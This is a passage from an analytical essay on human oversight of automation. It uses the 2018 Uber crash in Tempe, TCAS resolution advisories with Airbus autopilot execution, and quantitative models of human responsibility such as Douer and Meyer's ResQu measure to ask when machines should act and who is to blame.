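The 24 participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering, which they shared with the automation. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. The researchers compared haptic shared control with traded control. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both acted on the steering wheel continuously, and each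 could sense the other's force through it. Under traded control, only one of them steered at a time, and the driver took over by turning the wheel firmly enough.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because the researchers detected the driver's reaction differently in each mode. Still, the result fits the view that people who keep handling the controls remain more ready to use them.

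George and colleagues advise designers that higher trust can delay takeovers. This matches earlier research, but their own experiment does not show it. Drivers reported more trust under shared control, where they also reacted faster. They also felt more in control on trials in which they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. If so, a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of whether they could prevent a crash.

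Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between the modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would then have to intervene, which may have been enough to make them feel responsible. Some wrote that they felt less responsible when their hands were off the wheel or when the automation forced a movement on them. Others felt more responsible because they distrusted the system. The participants were mostly young people from a university, and the automation was deliberately simple, so the experiment is better evidence about how to study these feelings than about drivers in general.

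### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A computer was driving, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, watch the road and intervene if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

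| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a bend and the pedestrian comes into normal view |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, with no predicted movement | Looking down |
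| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

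The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies in the meantime. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within the system's braking limit after the pause, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

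The alert came too late for the operator to take over and stop the car. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. That estimate is cautious because it allows for the full braking time at the original speed, although a braking car covers less ground as it slows. From 44 mph, a car braking at 0.92 g stops in about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. So even if the brakes had worked instantly, the last chance to stop had passed almost a second before the alert. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system first recognised the emergency, would have left the operator about a tenth of a second to brake fully.

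Earlier on the same trip, the system had switched itself off with an alert, and Vasquez took the wheel 3 seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she failed at the other part of her job, detecting a problem that the system had not alerted her to. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. Vasquez had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

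The car's original safety equipment might have prevented the death. Volvo had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy gave similar results.

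The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

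### Who answered for it

The criminal case went forward only against the person in the driver's seat. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to a neighbouring county, whose attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no detailed reasons in her letter, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

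In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

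Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019). Because of the settlement and the guilty plea, no court decided at trial how much of the harm Uber was responsible for. In a later case, by contrast, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash on Autopilot. The NTSB's findings could not have answered the question about Uber either, because the agency does not assign legal blame and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

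*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in Vasquez's position. The timeline shows that the alert came too late for anyone to use. An attentive driver probably had time to act without it, however, so the late alert does not excuse her for looking away. The timeline also shows that Uber had made one person's attention the main protection against failures it knew its software would have.

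### Can a monitoring person be a reliable fallback?

The case against relying on a monitor applies even when that person is careful. The NTSB reviewed research on subjects from air traffic control to a ship's grounding, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This supports the earlier warning that *c* may fall as automation improves. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times under automation, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so an operator on that route would have seen day after day that looking away had no consequences.

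One remedy is to monitor the driver's attention. A camera-based system can detect that a driver is looking down and sound a warning long before any hazard appears. After the crash, Uber added real-time monitoring of its operators' attention and brought back the second person. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise continuously, and it requires them to check that the driver stays engaged. Such checks would probably have caught the long glances in Tempe, one of which lasted 26.5 seconds. They are worse at detecting a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

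The other reply is to have the car stop by itself, so that the person's failure is less dangerous. This works well when the system detects that it has reached a limit, but it doesn't help when the system fails to detect a problem. In Tempe, the software detected nothing that called for a safe stop until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Suppose a fleet reaches the limits of its automation 1,000 times, and the system recognises 950 of them and requests a takeover. If drivers answer 90% of the requests, the other 95 end in an automatic stop. In the remaining 50 cases the system makes no request, and if drivers catch 60% of these, 20 go uncorrected. Better takeover requests would reduce the 95 stops but not the 20 dangerous cases. To reduce those, the designer has to make the system better at recognising its limits, keep the driver attentive or add an independent safeguard, such as the emergency braking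 that Uber had switched off.

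## Shortening the delay, including by letting the machine act

Automatic emergency braking removes the driver's delay because the driver no longer has to act. This is the largest change a designer can make to the division of work between person and machine, but smaller changes can also save time. Aviation has tried a rule about which instruction takes priority, training with feedback from flight data, displays that show the exact control movement and, finally, automatic execution.

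### A rule that makes the decision in advance

A pilot who receives a climb RA while a controller is ordering a descent needs time to choose between them. The European rule SERA.11014 settles the choice in advance. Britain has kept the text, which its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.

Under the rule, pilots must follow an RA immediately, even if air traffic control instructs otherwise, and must promptly follow any change to the RA. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction or deviate further than the RA requires, and they must return to their clearance once the conflict is over.

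Pilots need not follow an RA if doing so "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft", but they must never manoeuvre the opposite way. A pilot who cannot safely climb should therefore stay level rather than descend, because the other aircraft may be descending under its own RA. The stall, wind-shear and terrain warnings that take priority over an RA can also end it, according to SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of safety and performance requirements. A pilot who obeys one of these warnings therefore does not normally have to manoeuvre against an active RA.

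Under the CAA text, the controller's duty to keep the aircraft apart stops when the aircraft leaves its clearance or the pilot reports the RA, whichever comes first. It resumes once the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or the crew acknowledges a new one. A busy crew may start to climb before it has time to report, so for a few seconds the controller can be free of this duty without knowing it and may still issue instructions. The rule allows for this by requiring the pilot to ignore them.

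A rule of this kind takes almost no effort to introduce, but it shortens only the time spent deciding. It was in force when European crews followed just 55% of their RAs. It is also designed to remove most of the pilot's ability to catch wrong advice, so it suits only a system whose advice is nearly always good.

### Training and feedback

In the simulator experiments of Pritchett and Fleming, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme improved it. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an RA's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Most failures were therefore brief, and practice is a reasonable remedy for those.

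In *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement on the first European compliance figures, the pilots' and controllers' federations called for recurrent training. According to Airbus, modern training programmes recommend practising the RA procedure at least once every three years. Real RAs are so rare that pilots do nearly all their practice in the simulator.

Feedback can come from flight recorders. IATA advises airlines to have procedures for reporting and analysing RAs, to give crews feedback and to check flight data regularly. But one airline has few RAs to learn from. At the corrected European rate of one RA per 7,250 flight hours, an airline with 50 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year would have about 24 RAs a year, and only about nine would be anything other than a Level Off. The airline would need several years to find out whether its pilots climb too gently, unless it pooled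 its data with other airlines.

### Showing the pilot what to do with the controls

In the conventional procedure, the instruments show which vertical speeds are safe, and the pilot has to find the pitch that produces one of them. Paule Botargues, who led the development of Airbus's alternative, explained in the safety magazine HindSight (2008) that the RA surprises pilots, who must then immediately use a technique they rarely practise. She considered surprise and stress the root cause of late, opposite and excessive responses.

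Airbus's mode uses two flight director bars to show how far to raise or lower the nose, and the pilot keeps them centred. If the flight director is off when the RA arrives, the bars appear automatically. The pilot still does all the flying but no longer has to work out the pitch.

This should help with weak and excessive responses, but it cannot help a pilot who does nothing. The evidence for it is also thin. SESAR expected the bars to improve manual responses but did not test them.

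A related function, Airbus's TCAS Alert Prevention, prevents some RAs. If a traffic advisory comes as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the function reduces the vertical speed earlier than usual. SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* summarises simulations in which such a function made an RA about 30 times less likely when an aircraft was levelling off near another. Pilots would then get fewer needless RAs, but also less experience of responding to RAs.

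### How an Airbus flies an RA by itself

The same mode can control the autopilot. The procedure that Airbus describes has three stages:

1. When a traffic advisory comes, the mode arms and the word "TCAS" appears on the display. The pilot announces "TCAS blue" and checks that the automatic throttle is on.
2. When an RA follows, the autopilot changes the vertical speed to a value 200 feet per minute inside the safe range. The pilot watches the indicator to check that it gets there.
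3. When the conflict is over, the autopilot returns towards the selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot adjusts this to the controller's instructions.

The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any point. IATA and EUROCONTROL require the pilot to do so if the autopilot does not hold the commanded vertical speed, so the pilot's job changes from flying the manoeuvre to detecting a failure in it. The crew must still tell the controller about the RA.

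Airbus added the 200 feet per minute because its trials with pilots showed that a needle on the edge of the safe range could mislead them. The added 200 feet per minute also produces most of the extra height in a climb. In the 25-second encounter used earlier, the standard pilot gains about 460 feet. An autopilot that starts after 4 seconds with the same acceleration and climbs at 1,700 feet per minute gains about 545. The earlier start accounts for only 25 of the extra 85 feet.

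Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. There were probably few RAs, about 143 if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs were as frequent as in European airspace. The 91% is also not a compliance rate, since it doesn't measure how well the autopilot flew or whether crews had good reasons to disconnect it in the other 9%. Still, a crew that does nothing now follows the RA instead of ignoring it, so a surprised crew is much more likely to end up on the right path.

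### The SESAR simulations

SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* describes a 2011 study that simulated what would happen if aircraft of every make had such a mode. The simulated encounters were based on European traffic and used models of pilot response and altimeter error. Airbus, which sells the function, was one of the organisations that approved the report.

The researchers gave the autopilot a delay of 3, 4, 5 or 7 seconds and an acceleration of 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30 g. They also tried 0.15 g with the 3-second delay. For comparison, they simulated pilots who flew by hand. Of these pilots, 20% did not respond (30% at low altitude and 10% higher up), and the rest responded exactly as TCAS assumes.

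Nobody knew how many of the crews that ignore an RA when flying by hand would let an autopilot fly it, so the study covered both extremes. Its partial-compliance case assumes that all of these crews override the autopilot, and its full-compliance case assumes that every crew with the autopilot mode lets it fly the RA.

The main result is the risk ratio, which is the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. The ratio was 32.3% with manual flying. The table gives results for an acceleration of 0.25 g.

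| Autopilot delay | Half of aircraft have the mode, partial compliance | Half, full compliance | All aircraft, partial compliance | All, full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 31.1% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 s | 31.5% | 22.0% | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 s | 32.0% | 22.6% | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 s | 35.1% | 27.0% | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a 4-second delay in all aircraft, more accurate flying lowers the risk ratio only from 32.3% to 30.9%. Getting every crew to comply lowers it further, to 12.5%. More than nine-tenths of the benefit comes from crews who would otherwise have done nothing. SESAR reached the same conclusion. In a second comparison, the manual pilots' responses varied in speed and strength, as real pilots' responses do, and the risk ratio was only slightly higher, at 33.2%.

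A slow autopilot can be worse than a pilot. When the autopilot takes 5 seconds to respond, with partial compliance in all aircraft, the risk ratio is slightly higher than with manual flying. This is because the study's autopilot took 5 seconds to respond to both the first RA and a changed one, whereas a standard pilot takes 5 seconds for the first but only 2.5 seconds for a changed one.

Acceleration mattered less than delay. With a 4-second delay and full compliance in all aircraft, raising it from 0.20 to 0.30 g lowered the risk ratio from 13.8% to 12.3%. SESAR recommended a delay of 4 seconds or less. Its later requirements are slightly more flexible and accept any response that moves the aircraft at least as far as one of these would:

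- 3 seconds and 0.15 g;
- 4 seconds and 0.20 g;
- 5 seconds and 0.30 g.

In the 25-second encounter, and with the extra 200 feet per minute, all three gain between 525 and 540 feet.

The size of the benefit depends largely on the assumption about non-responders. The fairer of the two radar methods classed about 10% of European responses as absent or opposite, half the share in the simulation, but it also found many more weak responses than the standard pilot model allows. Some crews will also switch the autopilot off. If 9% did so and then ignored the RA, and the risk changed in proportion, the risk ratio would be about 21%, still a third lower than with manual flying.

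### Using the saved time to warn later

A faster response also lets TCAS wait longer before it issues an RA. SESAR simulated RAs that came 3 seconds later than normal, with an autopilot that responded after 2 seconds. The manoeuvre began at about the same time as a standard pilot's would have under the normal thresholds.

The risk ratio was about 60% lower than with manual flying, nearly as good as the best results with normal warning times. The operational benefits were greater. The number of aircraft that received an RA fell by 7%, the number told to cross the other aircraft's altitude fell by 13%, and complicated sequences of RAs fell by 41%. In one unusual encounter, the later warning reduced the separation from 1,200 feet to 50, because TCAS commanded a climb through the other aircraft's altitude just before that aircraft also began to climb.

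SESAR called the idea promising, but issuing the RA later uses up the time a pilot would need to take over from the autopilot. A 3-second delay cuts the pilot's available time in the 25-second encounter from 9.4 seconds to 6.4, and above 42,000 feet from 5.4 seconds to 2.4. A designer who adopts later warnings should therefore restore the normal thresholds whenever the autopilot is off.

### The pilots' conditions

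In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set conditions for automatic execution rather than rejecting it. The table compares the main conditions with Airbus's design and SESAR's requirements.

| Condition | Reply |
|---|---|
| The pilot can fly the RA by hand with the same guidance | Met by the flight director |
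| The manoeuvre is gentle and no larger than necessary | Met, apart from the 200 ft/min margin |
| The mode does not work below 1,500 feet above ground | Not met: the mode follows TCAS's own lower limits |
| The pilot can disconnect the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre | Met, but the crew cannot disable the automatic mode alone in advance |
| A warning comes before the flight path changes | Normally met by the traffic advisory |
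| The aircraft can return to its cleared path | Met by guidance to the selected altitude |
| The display shows that the manoeuvre will avoid the other aircraft | Partly met: it shows that the aircraft is following the RA |

IFALPA wants the height limit to avoid needless manoeuvres during take-off and landing. TCAS issues RAs down to about 1,000 feet, and SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* confirms that only the ordinary TCAS limits apply to the mode. In the lowest altitude band, a pilot has 1.4 seconds to reach the target separation in a level encounter, so IFALPA's limit would return the task to the pilot when there is least time to do it. IFALPA's case depends on how often RAs at that height are needless, which neither side quantifies.

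The other disagreement is about authority. In *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), a paper on all systems that move the controls or change engine power, IFALPA wants pilots to have "full and sole authority" to choose the level of automation. SESAR does not let crews disable the automatic response in advance while leaving RAs on, because the other aircraft's TCAS may be coordinating with theirs and depend on a manoeuvre that the crew does not make. A crew that does not intend to follow RAs should switch them off, so that the other aircraft's TCAS does not depend on that crew's response.

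SESAR has the better argument. Its pilots can still stop any manoeuvre they think is wrong, and the restriction protects people in another aircraft who have no say.

IFALPA also wants new systems only where they address a proven safety problem, and the compliance record shows one. IFALPA's worry that pilots will rely too much on automation is harder to answer, because overreliance would show only when the automation failed.

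### What can go wrong with automatic execution

In September 2021, the mode was active on 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family, so most aircraft that could have it did not use it. Many pilots therefore need two procedures, because they leave the autopilot on when the mode is active but must disconnect it at once when it is not.

Airbus argues that mixed fleets are "not an issue", since crews can check the aircraft's equipment before the flight, see the word "TCAS" when a traffic advisory comes and train for both procedures. But waiting for an autopilot that cannot fly the RA is a more serious mistake than needlessly disconnecting one that can. The pilot who disconnects still has the flight director bars, while the pilot who waits loses time, and the only cue is that "TCAS" is missing from the display. An airline with both kinds of aircraft should particularly practise responding when the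 autopilot cannot fly the RA.

Pilots' skill at flying RAs by hand will also fade. At the corrected European rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year gets an RA about every nine years. If that pilot leaves the autopilot on in 91% of RAs, they would fly one by hand about once a century. SESAR requires an alert if the mode fails during an RA, and the pilot then has to take over partway through a manoeuvre they may know only from the simulator.

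Pilots tend to take over from the autopilot in the hardest encounters. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) cites an earlier experiment in which pilots let the autopilot fly the resolution advisory (RA) in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and the controller's instructions contradicted it. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with RAs to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Training should concentrate on these cases, since explaining such an RA in advance is easier than persuading a pilot to trust it during the encounter.

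The end of an RA can also cause problems. Pritchett reports that pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using. The automatic manoeuvre had also in effect erased the controller's speed and altitude targets. A simple remedy would be a display that restored the earlier settings, or at least listed them.

The advice itself can also be false. Since 2012, air traffic organisations have reported RAs for conflicts that did not exist, mainly on A320-family aircraft. EASA's *AD 2017-0091R2* (2017) traces them to one model of TCAS processor in a particular configuration. An autopilot would follow such an RA immediately, but under the precedence rule a pilot should do the same, so automation adds less to this risk than it first appears.

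### When to move execution to the machine

The earlier break-even test assumed that a machine executes its own advice perfectly and that nobody can stop it. With a monitoring pilot, two more quantities are needed. Let *m* be the share of good advice that still fails, because the crew disconnects the autopilot or the equipment breaks down. Let *c*′ be the share of wrong advice that the monitoring crew stops. Leaving aside the cost of delay, automatic execution then reduces failures when

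(1 − *e*)(*f* − *m*) > *e*(*c* − *c*′).

The left side is the good advice that people no longer spoil, and the right side is the wrong advice that they no longer catch.

For RAs, *f* is 0.45 by the fairer radar method. If every disconnection in Airbus's data counts as a failure, *m* is 0.09, provided that the autopilot itself flies correctly. An RA is wrong if following it makes the encounter more dangerous. Even if pilots flying by hand catch every wrong RA and monitoring pilots catch none, which is an assumption very unfavourable to the machine, the machine does better unless more than about 26% of RAs are wrong. If weak responses count as successes, *f* is only 0.15 and the limit falls to about 6%. The European data contain no evidence that harmful RAs are anywhere near that common, so the case for automatic execution is strong.

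Even if the machine passes this test, the designer should check that a failure would be obvious, that the person can stop the machine with one simple action, and that enough time would remain to do the job by hand. Where no time would remain, the machine needs a backup that does not depend on the person.

Automatic sepsis treatment fails the test at the first step. Clinicians in the TREWS study confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If just half of the rest were false alarms, about 31% of the alerts were wrong, and clinicians caught them. Unless automatic treatment could catch those errors another way, it would do better only if staff were mishandling at least 45% of the good alerts. A hospital in that position should speed up the human response instead.

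## Judging how far the person who acted is responsible

A person who carries out a machine's advice is nearly always one cause of what follows, but does not always deserve blame for it. Investigators have to judge blame from the information the person had at the time. Once everyone knows the advice was wrong, it is easy to believe the person should have noticed.

### Five questions about the person

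An investigator can take these questions in order:

1. Did the person know what was happening? They must have noticed the advice or the hazard and understood it. They must also have known the relevant limits of the machine, which depends on what their training covered.
2. Did they have time? Compare the time budget with how long people in that position take, including the slower ones. Above 42,000 feet, for example, the ordinary variation in pilots' delays is enough to make many of them miss the target separation in a level encounter, so a late start there reveals little about one pilot's care.
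3. Did they have a real alternative? It must be something they had the authority and skill to do, and it must have been likely to reduce the harm. Rejecting the advice is barely an alternative if the employer punishes everyone who does so.
4. Did they have a reason to doubt the advice? A contradictory instrument or a known fault is a reason. Knowing that machines sometimes make mistakes is not enough, because that is equally true when the advice is good.
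5. If they lacked knowledge, time or an alternative, who brought that about? A driver who had no time because of a phone is in a different position from one whose car sounded the alarm too late.

The table applies the questions to three cases from earlier sections.

| | Pilot who follows a false RA | Uber's operator in Tempe | Nurse who gets a sepsis alert but may not prescribe |
|---|---|---|---|
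| Knowledge | Knew of the RA, but not that the conflict did not exist | Knew that her job was to watch the road | Knew of the alert |
| Time | Enough to follow the RA, hardly any to investigate it | 2 to 4 seconds, had she been watching | Enough |
| Alternative | Only if following the RA would endanger the aircraft | Brake or steer | Call a doctor |
| Reason to doubt | Usually none | There was no advice to doubt | Depends on the patient |
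| Who brought it about | The maker of the faulty equipment | She looked away, and Uber had left her alone in the car | The hospital, which set the rule |

The pilot deserves little or no blame, even if the manoeuvre causes harm. The operator deserves some, because she could probably have prevented the death, but Uber's decisions made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. The nurse is responsible for calling a doctor promptly, but not for any delay after that.

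### Who answers when the machine chose the action

These verdicts rest on the assumption that a person's responsibility depends on how much control they really had. Others hold the long-standing view that whoever acts last is responsible for the act. They argue that a machine cannot deserve blame, that the last person had the final chance to prevent the harm, and that a clear rule gives people a reason to stay alert. The prosecutor in the Tempe case argued similarly when he replied that the operator had only one job.

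In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later human act can break the link between an earlier cause and the harm if that act is free, deliberate and informed. A surprised pilot who has five seconds to obey a compulsory instruction hardly meets that description. A doctor who reads a recommendation, examines the patient and then prescribes the drug comes much closer.

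Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, thinks that people often unfairly blame the last person to act. She calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who had little control absorbs the moral and legal blame for the system's failures, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447. Elish is describing where blame tends to fall, and an operator in that position may still have made a mistake.

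The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004, that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. Normally the maker or the operator is responsible because they can predict and control the machine. But a machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that neither of them set or could have foreseen. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. The argument does not apply to TCAS, whose rules are fixed and published, but it could apply to medical software that changes with each hospital's data.

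Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that most current automated cars and military robots do not act independently, but as collaborators whose actions humans initiate, supervise and manage. This leaves much less room for a gap in responsibility. The reply is convincing when people really do supervise the system, but weaker when a physician appears as the prescriber of drugs that software prescribed alone.

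Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from what a designer should aim for, which they call meaningful human control. George and colleagues, whose simulator study tested drivers' sense of control, summarise its two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace responsibility for the behaviour to at least one person.

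Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person may be a designer or a manager and does not have to be at the controls.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition because its software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though everyone involved wanted the car to avoid pedestrians. The tracing condition is harder to assess, because the operator knew she was responsible for watching the road, while the engineers knew far more about how the software could fail. The two conditions help a designer find such weaknesses before an accident, but they are less useful for dividing blame afterwards, because a system can satisfy the tracing condition whether one person is responsible or several.

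### A measure of the person's contribution

Someone who almost always does what the machine proposes may contribute little to the outcome, whatever their formal role. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) express this contribution as a number between 0 and 1, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0.

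If the person has the final word, the measure is

responsibility = *H*(action given the advice) / *H*(action),

where *H* stands for entropy. The bottom line is how uncertain the person's action is to someone who has not seen the advice. The top line is how uncertain it still is to someone who has. If the advice settles the action completely, the person scores 0, and if the advice makes no difference, the person scores 1.

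Suppose the machine advises "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the person departs from both kinds of advice equally often, with probability *q*. Then the person also says yes half the time, so the bottom line is 1 bit. The score is therefore

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

For a person who departs from the advice 5% of the time, the score is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29. For a person who departs 30% of the time, it is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.515, or about 0.88. The score rises steeply at first because even rare departures make every action a little uncertain.

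Douer and Meyer also calculate what the score would be for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is. The score falls as the machine gets better at telling real cases from false ones, and rises as the person does. In their example, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person on a standard scale of sensitivity. It is about 40% to 60% if both are equally good, and about 60% to 80% if both are equally poor.

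The score also depends on what the designer and the user each want. A designer may set an alarm to catch every hazard, while the user may care more about avoiding false alarms. A rational user then relies less on the machine, even if it is very good. In one calculation, a large difference in priorities raises the user's score from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that policies to keep a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because a person can have a formal role but almost no influence.

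### Random disobedience and other objections

In a hypothetical case, two people review advice from the same machine. The advice is wrong 30% of the time, equally often for "yes" and "no". One reviewer overturns all of the wrong advice and none of the correct advice, while the other overturns 30% of the advice at random.

| | Responsibility score | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | 30% |
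| Reviewer who catches every error | 0.88 | 0% |
| Reviewer who overturns at random | 0.88 | 42% |

Both reviewers get the same score, although one removes all the errors and the other adds to them. A third reviewer who always did the opposite of the advice would score 0, because the advice would predict each action perfectly.

This objection is partly answered because the measure concerns causal responsibility, and the random reviewer does affect the outcomes and is a cause of the extra errors. The calculated version also assumes a rational person, who would never disobey at random. But the objection holds for scores based on real behaviour, so a high score cannot show that human control is meaningful.

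A low score also doesn't prove that the person was powerless. If a machine gives good advice a thousand times and an attentive pilot follows it every time, the pilot scores 0 but could have refused at any point. If the next advice is plainly wrong and the pilot still follows it, the earlier record doesn't excuse the mistake. The score describes average influence over many cases, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to judging a person after an accident.

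The score also doesn't account for time. A pilot who always follows the RA, but ten seconds late, scores 0 if the only recorded outcome is the direction flown. The score is also the same whether the machine waits for consent or acts unless the person vetoes it, even though the machine acts only in the second case if the person does nothing. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time and list it as future work. An analyst could reduce the problem by treating "followed late" as a separate outcome.

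Other measures are based on the alternatives open to each party. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines how blameworthy an action is relative to another the same party could have taken, and takes into account what each party knew. This definition is closer to the questions above about alternatives and knowledge. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures the responsibility of moving agents, such as cars, by how much one agent's movement reduces another's options.

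### Was a single decision reasonable?

Entropy can only be measured over many repetitions, so it cannot describe one accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. This second measure is the closest they come to answering the objection about random disobedience, because someone who overturns well-supported advice for no reason would score low on it.

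In their example, 20% of cases are real and the rest are false. The machine reports a real case, but what the person sees points strongly the other way, so the person rejects the advice. The case turns out to be real, and harm follows. The calculation goes like this:

1. From the machine's report alone, the probability of a real case is 72%.
2. From the person's observation alone, it is 1%.
3. From both together, it is 8%.
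4. The combined figure is much closer to the person's estimate than to the machine's, so the person supplied 79% of the information, by a standard measure of the distance between probabilities.
5. With the values that Douer and Meyer give to each outcome, rejecting the advice is worth 7.6 points on average, and accepting it is worth −8.4.

Rejecting the advice therefore gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness, despite the bad result. About 8% of such decisions will go wrong even when the person does everything right.

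The formula for reasonableness is *e*^(−*L*), where *L* is the expected value lost by not choosing the best action. The result depends on the units used to measure value. In another example, the second-best action scores 78%, but multiplying all the values by ten would reduce that to about 9% without changing anyone's preferences. An investigator should therefore report the expected values and treat the percentage with caution.

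The measure also scores the action, not the person's reasons for it. Someone who saw the same evidence as in the first example but rejected the advice out of habit would also score 1. Someone who never looked at the case would have only the machine's report to go on, and would score close to 0 for rejecting the advice. The investigator still has to find out what the person saw and thought.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

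Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors. They decided from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. The researchers controlled how hard the lengths were to tell apart and whether the light was right 69% or 87% of the time.

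Each student worked with both systems and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 30 students, compared two systems that were equally good at telling good items from bad. One weighed errors as the students did, while the other was so cautious that it also flagged 65% of the good items.

| Student's own accuracy | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
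| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

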